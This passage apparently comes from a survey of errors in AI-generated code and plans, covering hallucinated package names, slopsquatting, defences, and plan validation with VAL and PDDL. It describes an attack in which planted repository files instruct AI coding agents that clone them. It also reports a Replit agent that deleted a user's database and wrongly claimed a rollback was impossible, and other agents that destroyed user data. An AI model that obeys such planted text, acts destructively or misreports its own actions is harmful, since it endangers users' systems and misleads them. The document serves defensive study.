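| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out from the others. The best rate, however, is practically the same as the best in the baseline, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

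These rates depend heavily on the questions. Across the five models, questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow produced 2.3% to 3.1% invented mentions, and questions written by a language model produced 4.8% to 5.4%. Hillah and colleagues found almost none in code from specialized coding models on a standard set of realistic tasks, and they describe slopsquatting as a rare but serious risk. The questions in the table have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. But the models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that searches the registry first might do better.

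All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. A malicious package under one of these names could therefore reach users of four companies' models. More than half of the 104 differ by one character from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models overlap because the companies train on similar public text, in which people often refer to packages by informal names, and because the models extend naming conventions too far. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote code that loaded both a real package, `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, and an invented one, `@opentelemetry/auto`. Attackers cannot exploit this invented name, because npm lets only the owner of the `@opentelemetry` prefix publish under it, but most invented names have no such protection.

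### What the live checks corrected

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1% and 127 shared names. They compared the models' answers with lists of packages from 2025, so they counted any package published since then as invented. The fourth version queries each live registry with two methods and counts a name as absent only if both find nothing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package exists, its creation date has to be compared with the time of the model's answer, because the model still invented the name if someone registered it afterwards.

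The largest correction arose because a Python package can have different names for import and installation. For example, a program that uses the image library OpenCV contains the line `import cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. The earlier versions had counted many such correct import lines as invented packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

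Other studies have made similar errors. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that modules such as `math` come with Python and so do not appear on PyPI. Counting them as invented packages raised the measured hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points in their experiments. Churilov also checked for this error and found no such modules among the names.

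### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers because the list of shared names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026, one day after Churilov had disclosed it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. In the six months it stayed public, somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% in each group. The experiment was so small that it would probably have missed even a rise from 1% to 5%.

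Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. Of the 25 packages, one carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

The models also suggested at least 23 names, counted separately from the 104, that had belonged to malware the registries removed before the experiment. A model can therefore still recommend a name after the registry has removed the package for being malicious. The overlap doesn't show that attackers took those names from a model, because typosquatters were publishing malware under plausible names long before models wrote code.

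### A name that spread through instructions for agents

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security company Aikido, is a first-hand account of one invented package name, `react-codeshift`. Eriksen was searching public code for `npx` commands, which run a JavaScript package and download it first if necessary. The name seems to combine those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

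Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a single change in a public repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. A skill is a text file that tells an AI agent how to do a particular kind of task. At least two of these told agents to run `npx react-codeshift`. Other developers copied the repository, one of them into more than 30 of their own, and somebody translated the file into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories.

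The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. According to Eriksen, an unused package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automatic copying and security scans, and none after that. Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill. That is plausible, but 12 downloads are weak evidence, and there is no way to tell from the counts who downloaded the package. The account is better evidence of how an invented name spreads. The model made the error once and people then distributed it as documentation, so an agent could run the command even if its own model would never have invented the name.

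People also write documentation that refers to nonexistent packages. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for a database tool and getting an error because the package they named did not exist. If somebody had registered that name, `npx` would have shown only a prompt to confirm the installation, which does not indicate whether the package is safe. Eriksen would have agreed out of habit.

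### Invented repositories

Attackers can also claim other kinds of invented names. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) found that GPT and Llama models made up web domains, accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, and plugins for the automated systems that build software. Most of the build plugins the models recommended did not exist.

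Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested this kind of error on working products. A GitHub address consists of an owner and a repository name, as in `kavishdevar/librepods`. Users tend to remember only the repository name and ask a coding assistant to "clone librepods", or download a copy of it. If the assistant does not search for the owner, the model must supply one from memory. For recently created repositories that were popular at the time, models got the owner wrong in 92% of cases. The error resembles the birthday example in Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination, because a project's name does not reveal its owner. A larger model cannot remember a repository that appeared after its training.

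The attacker registers a repository address that models are likely to guess and puts instructions for AI agents in the repository's files. An assistant that downloads the repository may read and follow those instructions. Spira and colleagues made 20 attempts with each of eight combinations of coding tool and attack, and 20% to 65% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the combination. The tools included Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. With personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which install skills by name, 40% to 100% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers chose new and popular projects because an attacker would, so the rates do not apply to repositories in general. They informed the companies before publication.

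An attack that uses an invented package name depends on the developer's computer running the attacker's program. In this case, the attacker's text goes directly to the model, and the agent carries out the attack with whatever permissions it has.

### Which inventions better models avoid

When Dasu and colleagues gave open models impossible requests, larger models did much better on some kinds of request than on others. Some requests were impossible in theory, such as lossless compression that shrinks every file. Models with at most 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) complied with 84% of these, and models with at least 80 billion complied with 32%. For plausible packages, functions and features that do not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. For invented npm and Rust packages, even the large models wrote the code 85% of the time.

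Comparing the large and small models does not fully isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in age and training. The two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size (about 20 and 120 billion parameters), went along with 79% and 80% of the requests for plausible but nonexistent things. MiniMax-M3, another large model, went along with only 31%, but it also used up its whole output limit on 28 of 361 requests without giving an answer.

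Models were better at noticing names that looked wrong. They handled a misspelled package name correctly 86% of the time, but wrote code for a correctly spelled fictional npm package 94% of the time. They also hallucinated more often when a request asked for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when it was phrased as a quick question (44%).

DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's study, but in this benchmark it complied with all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. The results differ because Churilov let the model choose the packages, whereas Dasu and colleagues put a false name into the request. The higher figure would be a misleading estimate of everyday risk, but it is relevant to cases like `react-codeshift`, in which a document supplies the name. Dasu and colleagues tested only open models, so the leading commercial models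 may be better at refusing.

Models also invent names inside specialized products. Car software reads data such as speed through named signals, and the Vehicle Signal Specification is a standard catalogue of those names. Researchers asked three older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Codex, to write code for such signals. The code often contained syntax errors, invalid references, and calls that did not match the real programming interface. Neither a one-line request nor a request that included the catalogue produced a working program, even after several rounds of correction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o succeeded only when the prompt also contained a skeleton of the program.

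An outsider cannot register a made-up vehicle signal on a public website, so it is usually just a fault for the developer to find, like the operators that models invent in the specification language TLA+. The experiment also suggests that giving a model the correct names does not ensure that it uses them properly.

### Looking the name up

The simplest defence against invented packages is to extract every package name from the generated code and look it up in the registry. This takes little effort, and a missing entry proves that the package does not exist at that moment. But the result changes once someone registers the name. A lookup would have rejected `react-codeshift` in October 2025 but has accepted it since January 2026. Slopsquatting works only after the attacker has registered the name, so this check does not catch it.

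In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that combines a PyPI lookup with a classifier that judges existing packages by features such as their number of maintainers. Across 385 runs with small open models, it flagged 179 names. Half of these were already on PyPI, so the lookup alone would have accepted them, but the study does not show that any of the existing packages was malicious. The most frequent name was `pil`, which closely matches the import name of the package Pillow. About a third of the prompts were designed to make the models invent package names.

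### Restricting what the model can write

Another approach is to prevent the error while the model is writing. Giving the model a selection of real package names along with the question helps only sometimes. When Djire and colleagues tried this on eight small models, the average share of invented packages fell from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript seven of the eight models did worse. Further training can reduce inventions more. In one case, it lowered the rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model's score on a standard programming test also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7%.

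*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes it impossible for a model to produce a nonexistent package name, at least in install commands. A model generates text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. Once the model starts a `pip install` command, PackMonitor sets the probability to zero for every piece that could not lead to a name on a given list, and it allows the name to end only when it matches an entry completely.

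If the list contained only `numpy`, `numba` and `pandas`, the model could continue "num" with "p" or "b" but not with "t". After "numpy", it could end the name.

With PackMonitor and a list of 706,618 names from PyPI, five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters produced no invented packages. Without it, 3.3% to 8.4% of their recommendations were invented. PackMonitor made generation take 7% to 28% longer. Its guarantee is stronger than anything the other methods offer, but it covers only names after `pip install` in a chat answer, not dependency files or the work of complete coding agents. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, so the people who run the model have to install it.

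The restriction can also hide a mistake. In the small example above, a model about to write a name beginning with "numt" has to write `numpy` or `numba` instead, even if neither suits the task. The installation then succeeds, possibly with the wrong package, when it would otherwise have failed and alerted the developer. Liu and colleagues report that the models recommended roughly as many packages as before and scored the same on a general programming test, but neither result shows whether the substituted packages were the right ones. PackMonitor also allows an attacker's package if it is on the list.

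### Detectors and installation gates

Hillah and colleagues built a detector for packages that exist but look suspicious. It reads details from PyPI, including a package's age, its number of releases and whether it names an author. It then gives a probability, rather than a yes or no, that the name was invented or that an attacker has registered it.

For each rule, the detector starts from an estimate that can be read as a tally of *a* correct and *b* incorrect warnings, so the probability that a warning from that rule is correct is a/(a + b). If *k* of the next *n* warnings are correct, the probability becomes (a + k)/(a + b + n). For example, a rule with a tally of 3 correct and 7 incorrect warnings would start at 30%. If one of the next ten warnings were correct, the probability would fall to 4/20, or 20%.

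On 1,734 pieces of Python code, the detector raised ten warnings that a plain lookup would not have raised, each with a probability of about 30%. All ten concerned just two packages, and Hillah and colleagues acknowledge that these may well be legitimate young projects. That is too little evidence to tell whether 30% is accurate for this kind of warning. A patient attacker could also give a package an author, a description and several releases to make it look legitimate.

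A probability is useful for an installation gate, a check that can stop a package before it reaches a developer's computer or the finished software. A team might block everything above 90% and have a person examine anything between 20% and 90%. A gate has the advantage of checking every package, whether the name came from a model, a skill file or a human typing from memory, whereas PackMonitor checks only what its own model writes. The `npx` confirmation prompt before installation is also a gate, but a weak one, because it gives the user nothing to base a decision on.

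The strictest gate allows only packages that someone in the organization has examined and approved. It would block a newly registered slopsquat even if nobody had identified it as one, but people must review every new package, which is slow.

| Defence | Invented name, nobody has registered it | Invented name, attacker has registered it | Real package, wrong for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | stops it | lets it through | lets it through |
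| Restricted decoding with the full PyPI list | prevents it in install commands | lets it through once it is on the list | lets it through and may cause it |
| Detector using package details | stops it | may flag it | flags it only if the details look odd |
| Gate with an approved list | stops it | stops it, unless a reviewer approved it | lets it through if approved for other uses |

### A real package can still be the wrong one

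None of these defences reliably catches the error in the last column. In an example from Dasu and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M2.7 was asked how to read waveform files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals, and recommended `pip install pywfm`. That package exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. The name looks right for waveforms, the lookup succeeds, and the package is harmless, so the developer would discover the mistake only by reading its description or trying to use it.

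Djire and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. For each task, they listed real packages whose descriptions were close to what the task required, then counted how many of the models' recommendations were on the list. Even with ten suitable packages listed per task, only about 15% of the recommendations were among them. The true share of useful recommendations is probably higher, because comparing descriptions is a crude test and a program often needs supporting packages that have little to do with its main purpose. Still, far more than 15% of the recommended names existed, so a low rate of invented names does not imply good recommendations.

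Running the program or checking it against a formal specification can reveal a package that does the wrong job. These checks may miss a package that does the right job and also steals passwords, unless the tests or the specification cover what else the code is allowed to do.

Even the package that the developer intended may be unsafe. Li and Gao cite `ua-parser-js`, a genuine npm package with 7 million downloads a week, which attackers hijacked in 2021 to distribute malware. A model that recommended it would have named a real package, so checking that the name existed would not have revealed the problem.

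## Plans checked against a model of the world

A registry lookup can confirm that each action and object in a plan exists, but the plan can still fail because a step comes too early or depends on one that the plan leaves out. To catch these errors, a validator needs a model of what each action requires and what it changes.

### A three-step plan checked by hand

In PDDL, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that delivers a package to London. Suppose the truck and package both start in Paris, and a road connects the two cities.

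| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | truck in Paris, package in Paris | package on truck | package in Paris |
| drive | truck in Paris, Paris connected to London | truck in London | truck in Paris |
| unload | truck in London, package on truck | package in London | package on truck |

If *s* is the current state, the rule for each step is:

```
The action is allowed if:   every precondition is in s
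The next state is:          s, minus what becomes false, plus what becomes true
```

A plan is valid if the rule allows every action in turn and the last state contains every fact in the goal. In the plan "load, drive, unload", both preconditions of "load" are true at the start, and afterwards the package is on the truck. The truck is still in Paris, so "drive" is allowed and puts it in London. "Unload" requires the truck to be in London and the package to be on the truck, and both are true. The final state contains "package in London", so the plan is valid.

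Suppose a language model writes the same three actions in the order "drive, load, unload". The first step is allowed and moves the truck to London. The second step, "load", requires the truck to be in Paris, so the validator rejects the plan at that step.

The validator catches this only because somebody listed "truck in Paris" as a precondition of "load". Without that entry, "load" would require only that the package be in Paris. The validator would then accept the plan, even though it loads a package in Paris onto a truck in London and unloads it there.

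### What VAL guarantees

The standard validator for PDDL is VAL, which came out of the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced more than 5,000 plans. According to *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003), the competition began by fixing an exact meaning for its version of the language. Researchers then agreed on what a valid plan was, and a program could check whether a plan was valid. VAL also handles features that the truck example lacks, such as actions that take time and quantities that change continuously.

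VAL reads a domain file that describes the actions, a task file that gives the starting state and the goal, and a plan. Unless VAL itself has a bug, its acceptance of the plan guarantees that, beginning from the task file's starting state, every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal.

When VAL accepts a plan, that result covers only two files and a list of actions. VAL cannot check whether the truck is really in Paris, whether the road is open today, or whether the customer wanted the package in London. A rejection shows only that this plan fails in this model, and another plan may still work.

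### Generate and check

VAL became important for language models because the early ones planned badly. Corrêa and colleagues summarise a series of studies, most of them from 2023 and 2024, which argued that the models matched patterns and could not reason through several dependent steps. The tasks were small. In PlanBench, a widely used test set, the block-stacking tasks had at most five blocks, and the shortest solutions had at most 16 steps. The models still planned badly when they were asked to write out their reasoning or were trained further on plans. When researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with random strings, some models solved none of them.

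Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, co-wrote several of these studies. Drawing on them, Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan but can help with planning, in an arrangement they called LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan and external checkers test it. If a checker finds a fault, it reports the fault to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

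Nobody has to trust the language model, as with circuits that a model checker has approved. A poor generator slows planning but does not cause invalid plans to be accepted. SafePilot, which checks plans against temporal logic, uses the same kind of loop.

### Language models that match the planners

The finding that language models cannot plan is out of date. Corrêa and colleagues, who revised their study to include newer models, compared seven language models with three classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training. Some block-stacking tasks had as many as 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps.

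Each language model had one attempt per task and no other tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with random names, of 360 |
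|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won a main track of the 2023 competition. Gemini's lead is small and depends on the choice of domains. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, where the best planner solved 38, but only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The comparison also covers only tasks where any valid plan counts as a solution. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less computing power.

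The random names test whether a model works from the definitions in the files or from the usual meanings of words like "load" and "drive". Older models depended heavily on the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle by its structure, such as a grid on which an agent pushes boxes, and it may have remembered how to solve it. It recognised puzzles in four of the eight domains and never in the other four, but its net loss was seven tasks in each group, so recognising the puzzle does not seem to explain why it did so well.

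### What the failures mean without a validator

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, or 32%. The best classical planner failed on slightly more, but its failures are less dangerous because classical planners are sound, meaning that any plan they return is valid. When one fails, the user gets no plan. A language model's plan may be invalid, and an invalid plan of 300 steps looks much like a valid one. Some of the 115 failures may have been missing or unfinished answers, so a user without a validator would have received a wrong plan on at most 32% of the tasks. Most everyday tasks are much easier than these.

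Longer plans are riskier to leave unchecked, because a single bad step makes the whole plan invalid. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a 200-step plan would be correct 82% of the time and a 1,000-step plan 37% of the time. The best models probably do better than this on some tasks, since GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator. A robot that carries out an invalid plan finds the bad step only after it has done all the steps before it.

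VAL removes this danger with little computation, as long as someone has written a correct domain file. The study tested the language models without feedback, so a loop of the kind Kambhampati proposed could only increase the number of solved tasks. But anyone with a domain file can also run a classical planner and get the same guarantee in seconds on an ordinary computer. Language models are most attractive where nobody has written a domain file, and VAL cannot check a plan without one.

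### The folder that did not exist

Gemini CLI is a Google tool that lets a language model run commands on the user's computer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025 and links to a bug report and a transcript. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, published an account, which readers quoted and analyzed on the forum Hacker News.

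Gupta asked the tool to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into "anuraag_xyz project". The tool could not rename a folder while using it. It proposed to create a new folder beside the current one and move everything into that. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and then this:

```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots for the folder one level up. Gupta then could not find the new folder. When Gupta asked the tool to undo the changes, it could not find the files, and its output stated that the data was lost. By Gupta's account, `mkdir` had failed and the tool had carried on as if the command had succeeded.

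In the style of a PDDL domain file, the model of the world behind these commands would be:

```
create(d)
  precondition:   nothing called d exists
  effect:         d is a folder

move(f, d)
  preconditions:  f is in the current folder
                  d is a folder
                  d does not already contain something called f
  effects:        f is in d
                  f is no longer in the current folder
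```

The precondition that failed was "d is a folder". VAL would not have caught the error, even with this complete domain file. In the plan "create the folder, then move the files", the first action makes "d is a folder" true in the model, so the second is allowed and the plan is valid. VAL applies each effect exactly as the file states it and cannot detect that a command failed on a real disk.

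The tool would have avoided the damage if, before moving anything, it had checked with the operating system that the folder existed and stopped unless this was confirmed. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that Gupta's analysis blamed the lack of such a "read-after-write" check. The `move` command can also do this check. One reader on Hacker News showed that if the destination's name ends in a backslash, Windows treats it as a folder name and, if the folder doesn't exist, reports that it cannot find it and moves nothing.

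It is less clear what happened to the files. Gupta thought that Windows renames a moved file if the destination does not exist, so each file would have been named "anuraag_xyz project" and overwritten the one before. Several news sites repeated this as fact, but Gupta professed almost no knowledge of Windows commands and had written the analysis with AI help. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks before overwriting a file by default. A reader pointed out that this does not apply inside scripts, which the tool may have used, but added that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another reader noted that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and the tool's output showed none. A third maintained that Windows would have created the missing folder. The discussion did not settle the matter. On any of these accounts, the tool ran commands that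 removed files from their folder without confirming that the destination existed.

Other safeguards would have done less. Limiting the tool to its project folder would not have protected files inside that folder. The restriction may even have contributed to the error, since one reader suspected that `mkdir` failed because the new folder lay outside the permitted area. Asking the user to approve each command would have helped only if the user had noticed that the folder was missing, and the `move` command looked like what Gupta had asked for. A backup would have made the error harmless, though it would not have prevented it.

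An agent can also be wrong about what is possible. In the same month, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, the agent's output stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. Fortune (2026) describes a later case in which automation run by an AI agent erased a production system after the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion were no longer in place. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be set to ask for permission before it acts, but according to Fortune some programmers prefer to let it decide more by itself, partly to save time.

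### Robots and absent objects

The Gemini tool's picture of the disk became wrong while the plan was running, but a robot's plan can be wrong from the start if it refers to an object that is not in the room. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models by giving them household instructions and a list of the objects present. The models had to turn each instruction into formal goals, such as "the book is inside the carton", for a robot's planning software to work towards. The researchers made 2,574 prompts in which the instruction and the list did not match.

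They created the mismatch in four ways. They mentioned an absent object in passing, removed an object that the task needed, replaced names in the list with synonyms, or swapped the whole list for one from an unrelated room. The swapped lists caused the most trouble. In the VirtualHome simulator, the models' goals included between 20% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 71% (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model) of the absent objects that the researchers asked about. In a second simulator, BEHAVIOR, the range was 0% to 26%. BEHAVIOR's instructions are more concrete, such as putting a modem under a table, whereas VirtualHome has tasks like writing an email, where the model has to work out which objects it needs.

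Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. With the swapped lists in VirtualHome, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned 62% of the absent objects when it reasoned first and 47% when it did not. With synonyms, the figures were 8% with reasoning and 20% without. Reasoning may help a model work out that a "pail" is a bucket, but also help it fill in what a task normally requires. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

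Some of the errors the study counted would do no harm. In one example, the instruction was to shelve some books without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer. The model wrote the goal that the robot must not touch the printer, which the robot satisfies automatically because it cannot touch a printer that isn't there. A goal to put a book inside a carton when there is no book could cause harm, because the robot may search for the book or pick up something else.

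A program can find all these names by comparing the goals with the list of objects, just as a registry lookup finds an unregistered package, and can then refuse to pass the goals to the robot. Sending the problem back to the language model works less well. When the researchers told three of the smaller models which objects were missing, the rate for swapped lists in VirtualHome fell from 66–71% to 25–42%. General advice without the names reduced it only to 55–61%.

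The lookup does not help if the model substitutes a real object for the missing one. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model wrote the goal of turning on the shower. Another, asked to clean the dust off a vehicle, chose the bed and the door. These objects were all on the list, so a planner could have found a plan for either goal, and VAL would have accepted it. The right answer in both cases was to return no goal. The study did not have a robot carry out the goals, so it measures how often the models would have started a robot on a wrong task but not what the robot would then have done.

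### When a language model writes the model

Many plans exist only in ordinary language, with no domain file. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could supply the missing formal model, using plans from PlanBench for which the right answer was known. Each language model read a description of the situation, the possible actions, the goal and a plan. It then wrote a small system that goes through the plan's steps in order, and an LTL formula requiring that the goal eventually be true. The model checker NuSMV decided whether the system satisfied the formula. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly, without a formal model.

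| | GPT-4o writes the model | GPT-4o judges directly | GPT-5 writes the model | GPT-5 judges directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable result | 34.6% | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Correct, among usable results | 52.1% | 80.4% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| F1 score, among usable results | 51.5% | 80.0% | 96.3% | 99.65% |

The F1 score combines two rates. Of the plans that passed with GPT-5's formal models, 99.4% were valid, and of the valid plans, 93.3% passed. These figures exclude the 6.9% of cases in which NuSMV could not use GPT-5's output. If those cases count as failures, the method gave the right answer for about 89% of all plans.

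GPT-5 did better without the model checker and took about a third of the time. A person can read and correct the formal model, which is still an advantage, but these results don't support choosing the method for accuracy.

Ramani and colleagues write that the formal models can act as guarantees. NuSMV guarantees only that the system GPT-5 wrote satisfies the formula GPT-5 wrote. That guarantee applies to the real plan only if GPT-5 described the actions, the starting state and the goal correctly. If GPT-5 left "truck in Paris" out of the preconditions of "load", NuSMV would accept the impossible delivery, just as VAL would. Ramani and colleagues found several cases in which GPT-5's model passed the check but did not fully capture what the original plan was meant to do.

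The researchers also had the models describe plans under a looser rule than VAL's. An action changes the state only if its preconditions are true, and otherwise the system goes on to the next step. VAL rejects the plan "load, drive, unload, load", for example, because the truck is in London when the second "load" comes. Under the looser rule, that step does nothing, and the formula is true because the package has already reached London. Since the formula requires the goal to be true only "eventually", the check also accepts a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it, for example by putting the package back on the truck. Such cases must have been rare in the test, since so few invalid plans passed, but PlanBench contains small, tidy tasks that describe every action explicitly.

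In Corrêa and colleagues' study, the domain files came from the planning competition, so a language model that misunderstood an action could only produce a plan that VAL would reject. But here, and whenever a language model translates a task into PDDL, the model can write the same misunderstanding into the PDDL that the plan is checked against.

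## Planning problems that have a solution but state the wrong task

A classical planner uses the same two PDDL files as VAL, the domain file and the task file, also called the problem file. Often, engineers write the domain file once, a language model turns each user's request into a problem file, and the planner searches for a plan. Any plan it returns is valid for the two files, but the planner is not given the request, so if the problem file describes a different task, the planner solves that task instead.

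### One wrong goal fact

Suppose block c stands on block a, and block b stands next to them on the table. A user asks a robot arm for a tower with a on top, b in the middle and c at the bottom. The language model should write:

```
(:init  (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
        (clear b) (clear c) (arm-empty))
(:goal  (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The arm can move only clear blocks, one at a time, and only onto the table or another clear block. The table lists a planner's output for this goal and for three faulty ones.

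| Goal in the file | Plan | Tower, from the top |
|---|---|---|
| a on b, b on c | c to the table, b onto c, a onto b | a, b, c |
| a on b, c on a | c to the table, a onto b, c onto a | c, a, b |
| b on c | b onto c | b, c, a |
| a on b, c on b | none exists | – |

In the second row, one of the two goal facts is wrong. The plan is as short as possible and every step is allowed, so VAL would accept it, but it builds the wrong tower. In the third row, the model has left out a fact, and the planner finds a quick solution that puts block a at the bottom instead of the top. Only the error in the last row shows up, because the goal requires two blocks to stand directly on block b, which is impossible.

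A wrong starting state can do similar damage. If the file listed c as already on the table, the plan would leave out the first move. The real arm would put b onto c but could not then pick up a, because c would still be on top of it.

### When two problem files state the same task

To detect such errors, a benchmark needs a correct problem file for comparison. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides a reference file for each of 145,918 requests. One task can be written in many ways, so comparing the text of two files would not work. Instead, *Planetarium* defines two problems with the same actions as equivalent if the objects in one file can be paired with those in the other so that, after renaming, both problems have the same starting state and the same set of goal states.

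A goal state is a complete description of the world, whereas a goal in PDDL lists only some facts and leaves the rest open. The correct goal above lists two facts. Another correct file might add that c is on the table, that a is clear and that the arm is empty. With only three blocks, these extra facts follow from the first two, because no block is left to be under c, on top of a or in the arm. The two files therefore have the same goal states.

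Planetarium's program therefore adds every implied fact to both goals before it compares them. It must not add facts that the goal doesn't imply. If there were a fourth block, d, then c could stand on d, and "c is on the table" would be an extra requirement. The rules for finding implied facts differ for every domain, and Zuo and colleagues worked them out for three: stacking blocks, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and a simplified version of a task in which robots paint floor tiles.

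The program then represents each problem as a graph, with a node for every object and every fact. Lines connect each fact to the objects it mentions. Labels on the lines give the order of the objects, so that "a on b" differs from "b on a", and show whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal. The problems are equivalent if the nodes of one graph can be matched one to one with those of the other so that all lines and labels agree. If a request does not specify which block goes where, as in "make a tower of three blocks", the program compares the starting states and the goals separately.

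The comparison ignores the names of objects, which is usually right but can make it accept the wrong task. If a, b and c had all started on the table, nothing in the starting state would distinguish them, so the program would treat the tower c, a, b as a renamed version of a, b, c, even though the user had asked for a particular order.

### GPT-4o in 2024

Zuo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the requests and the domain files. Of the problem files it wrote, 96.1% were parseable, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were correct. Every correct file was also solvable, so 69.6% of all the files were solvable but wrong (94.4 − 24.8). For a user who accepts any solvable file, this is the joint risk, the probability that an output is both accepted and wrong. About 74% of the files that user accepted would be wrong (69.6 divided by 94.4).

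Some of these files would not have made a robot do the wrong thing. The models often declared types for the objects, such as "block" or "ball", in domains that have no types, and their scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

Other models of the period did little better. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 of the requests. The best, LLaMA-3.1-405B, wrote an equivalent problem about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of parseable files but one of the lowest shares of equivalent ones.

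### A repair loop without a reference file

Outside a benchmark, nobody has a reference file to compare with. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, built a loop that uses only the request, the domain file and the model's draft. Each draft has to pass four checks:

1. A parser can read it.
2. It declares every object it uses, and its facts fit the domain file.
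3. A planner finds a plan, and VAL accepts the plan.
4. A language model acting as a critic finds that the draft matches the request.

If a check fails, the first model gets its draft back with a list of the faults and instructions to make the smallest edits that fix them. The loop ends when a draft passes all four checks, a new draft is identical to the last one, the checks produce no usable advice, or the model has made three attempts. Only the critic compares the draft with the request, so only it could catch the second and third goals in the blocks example.

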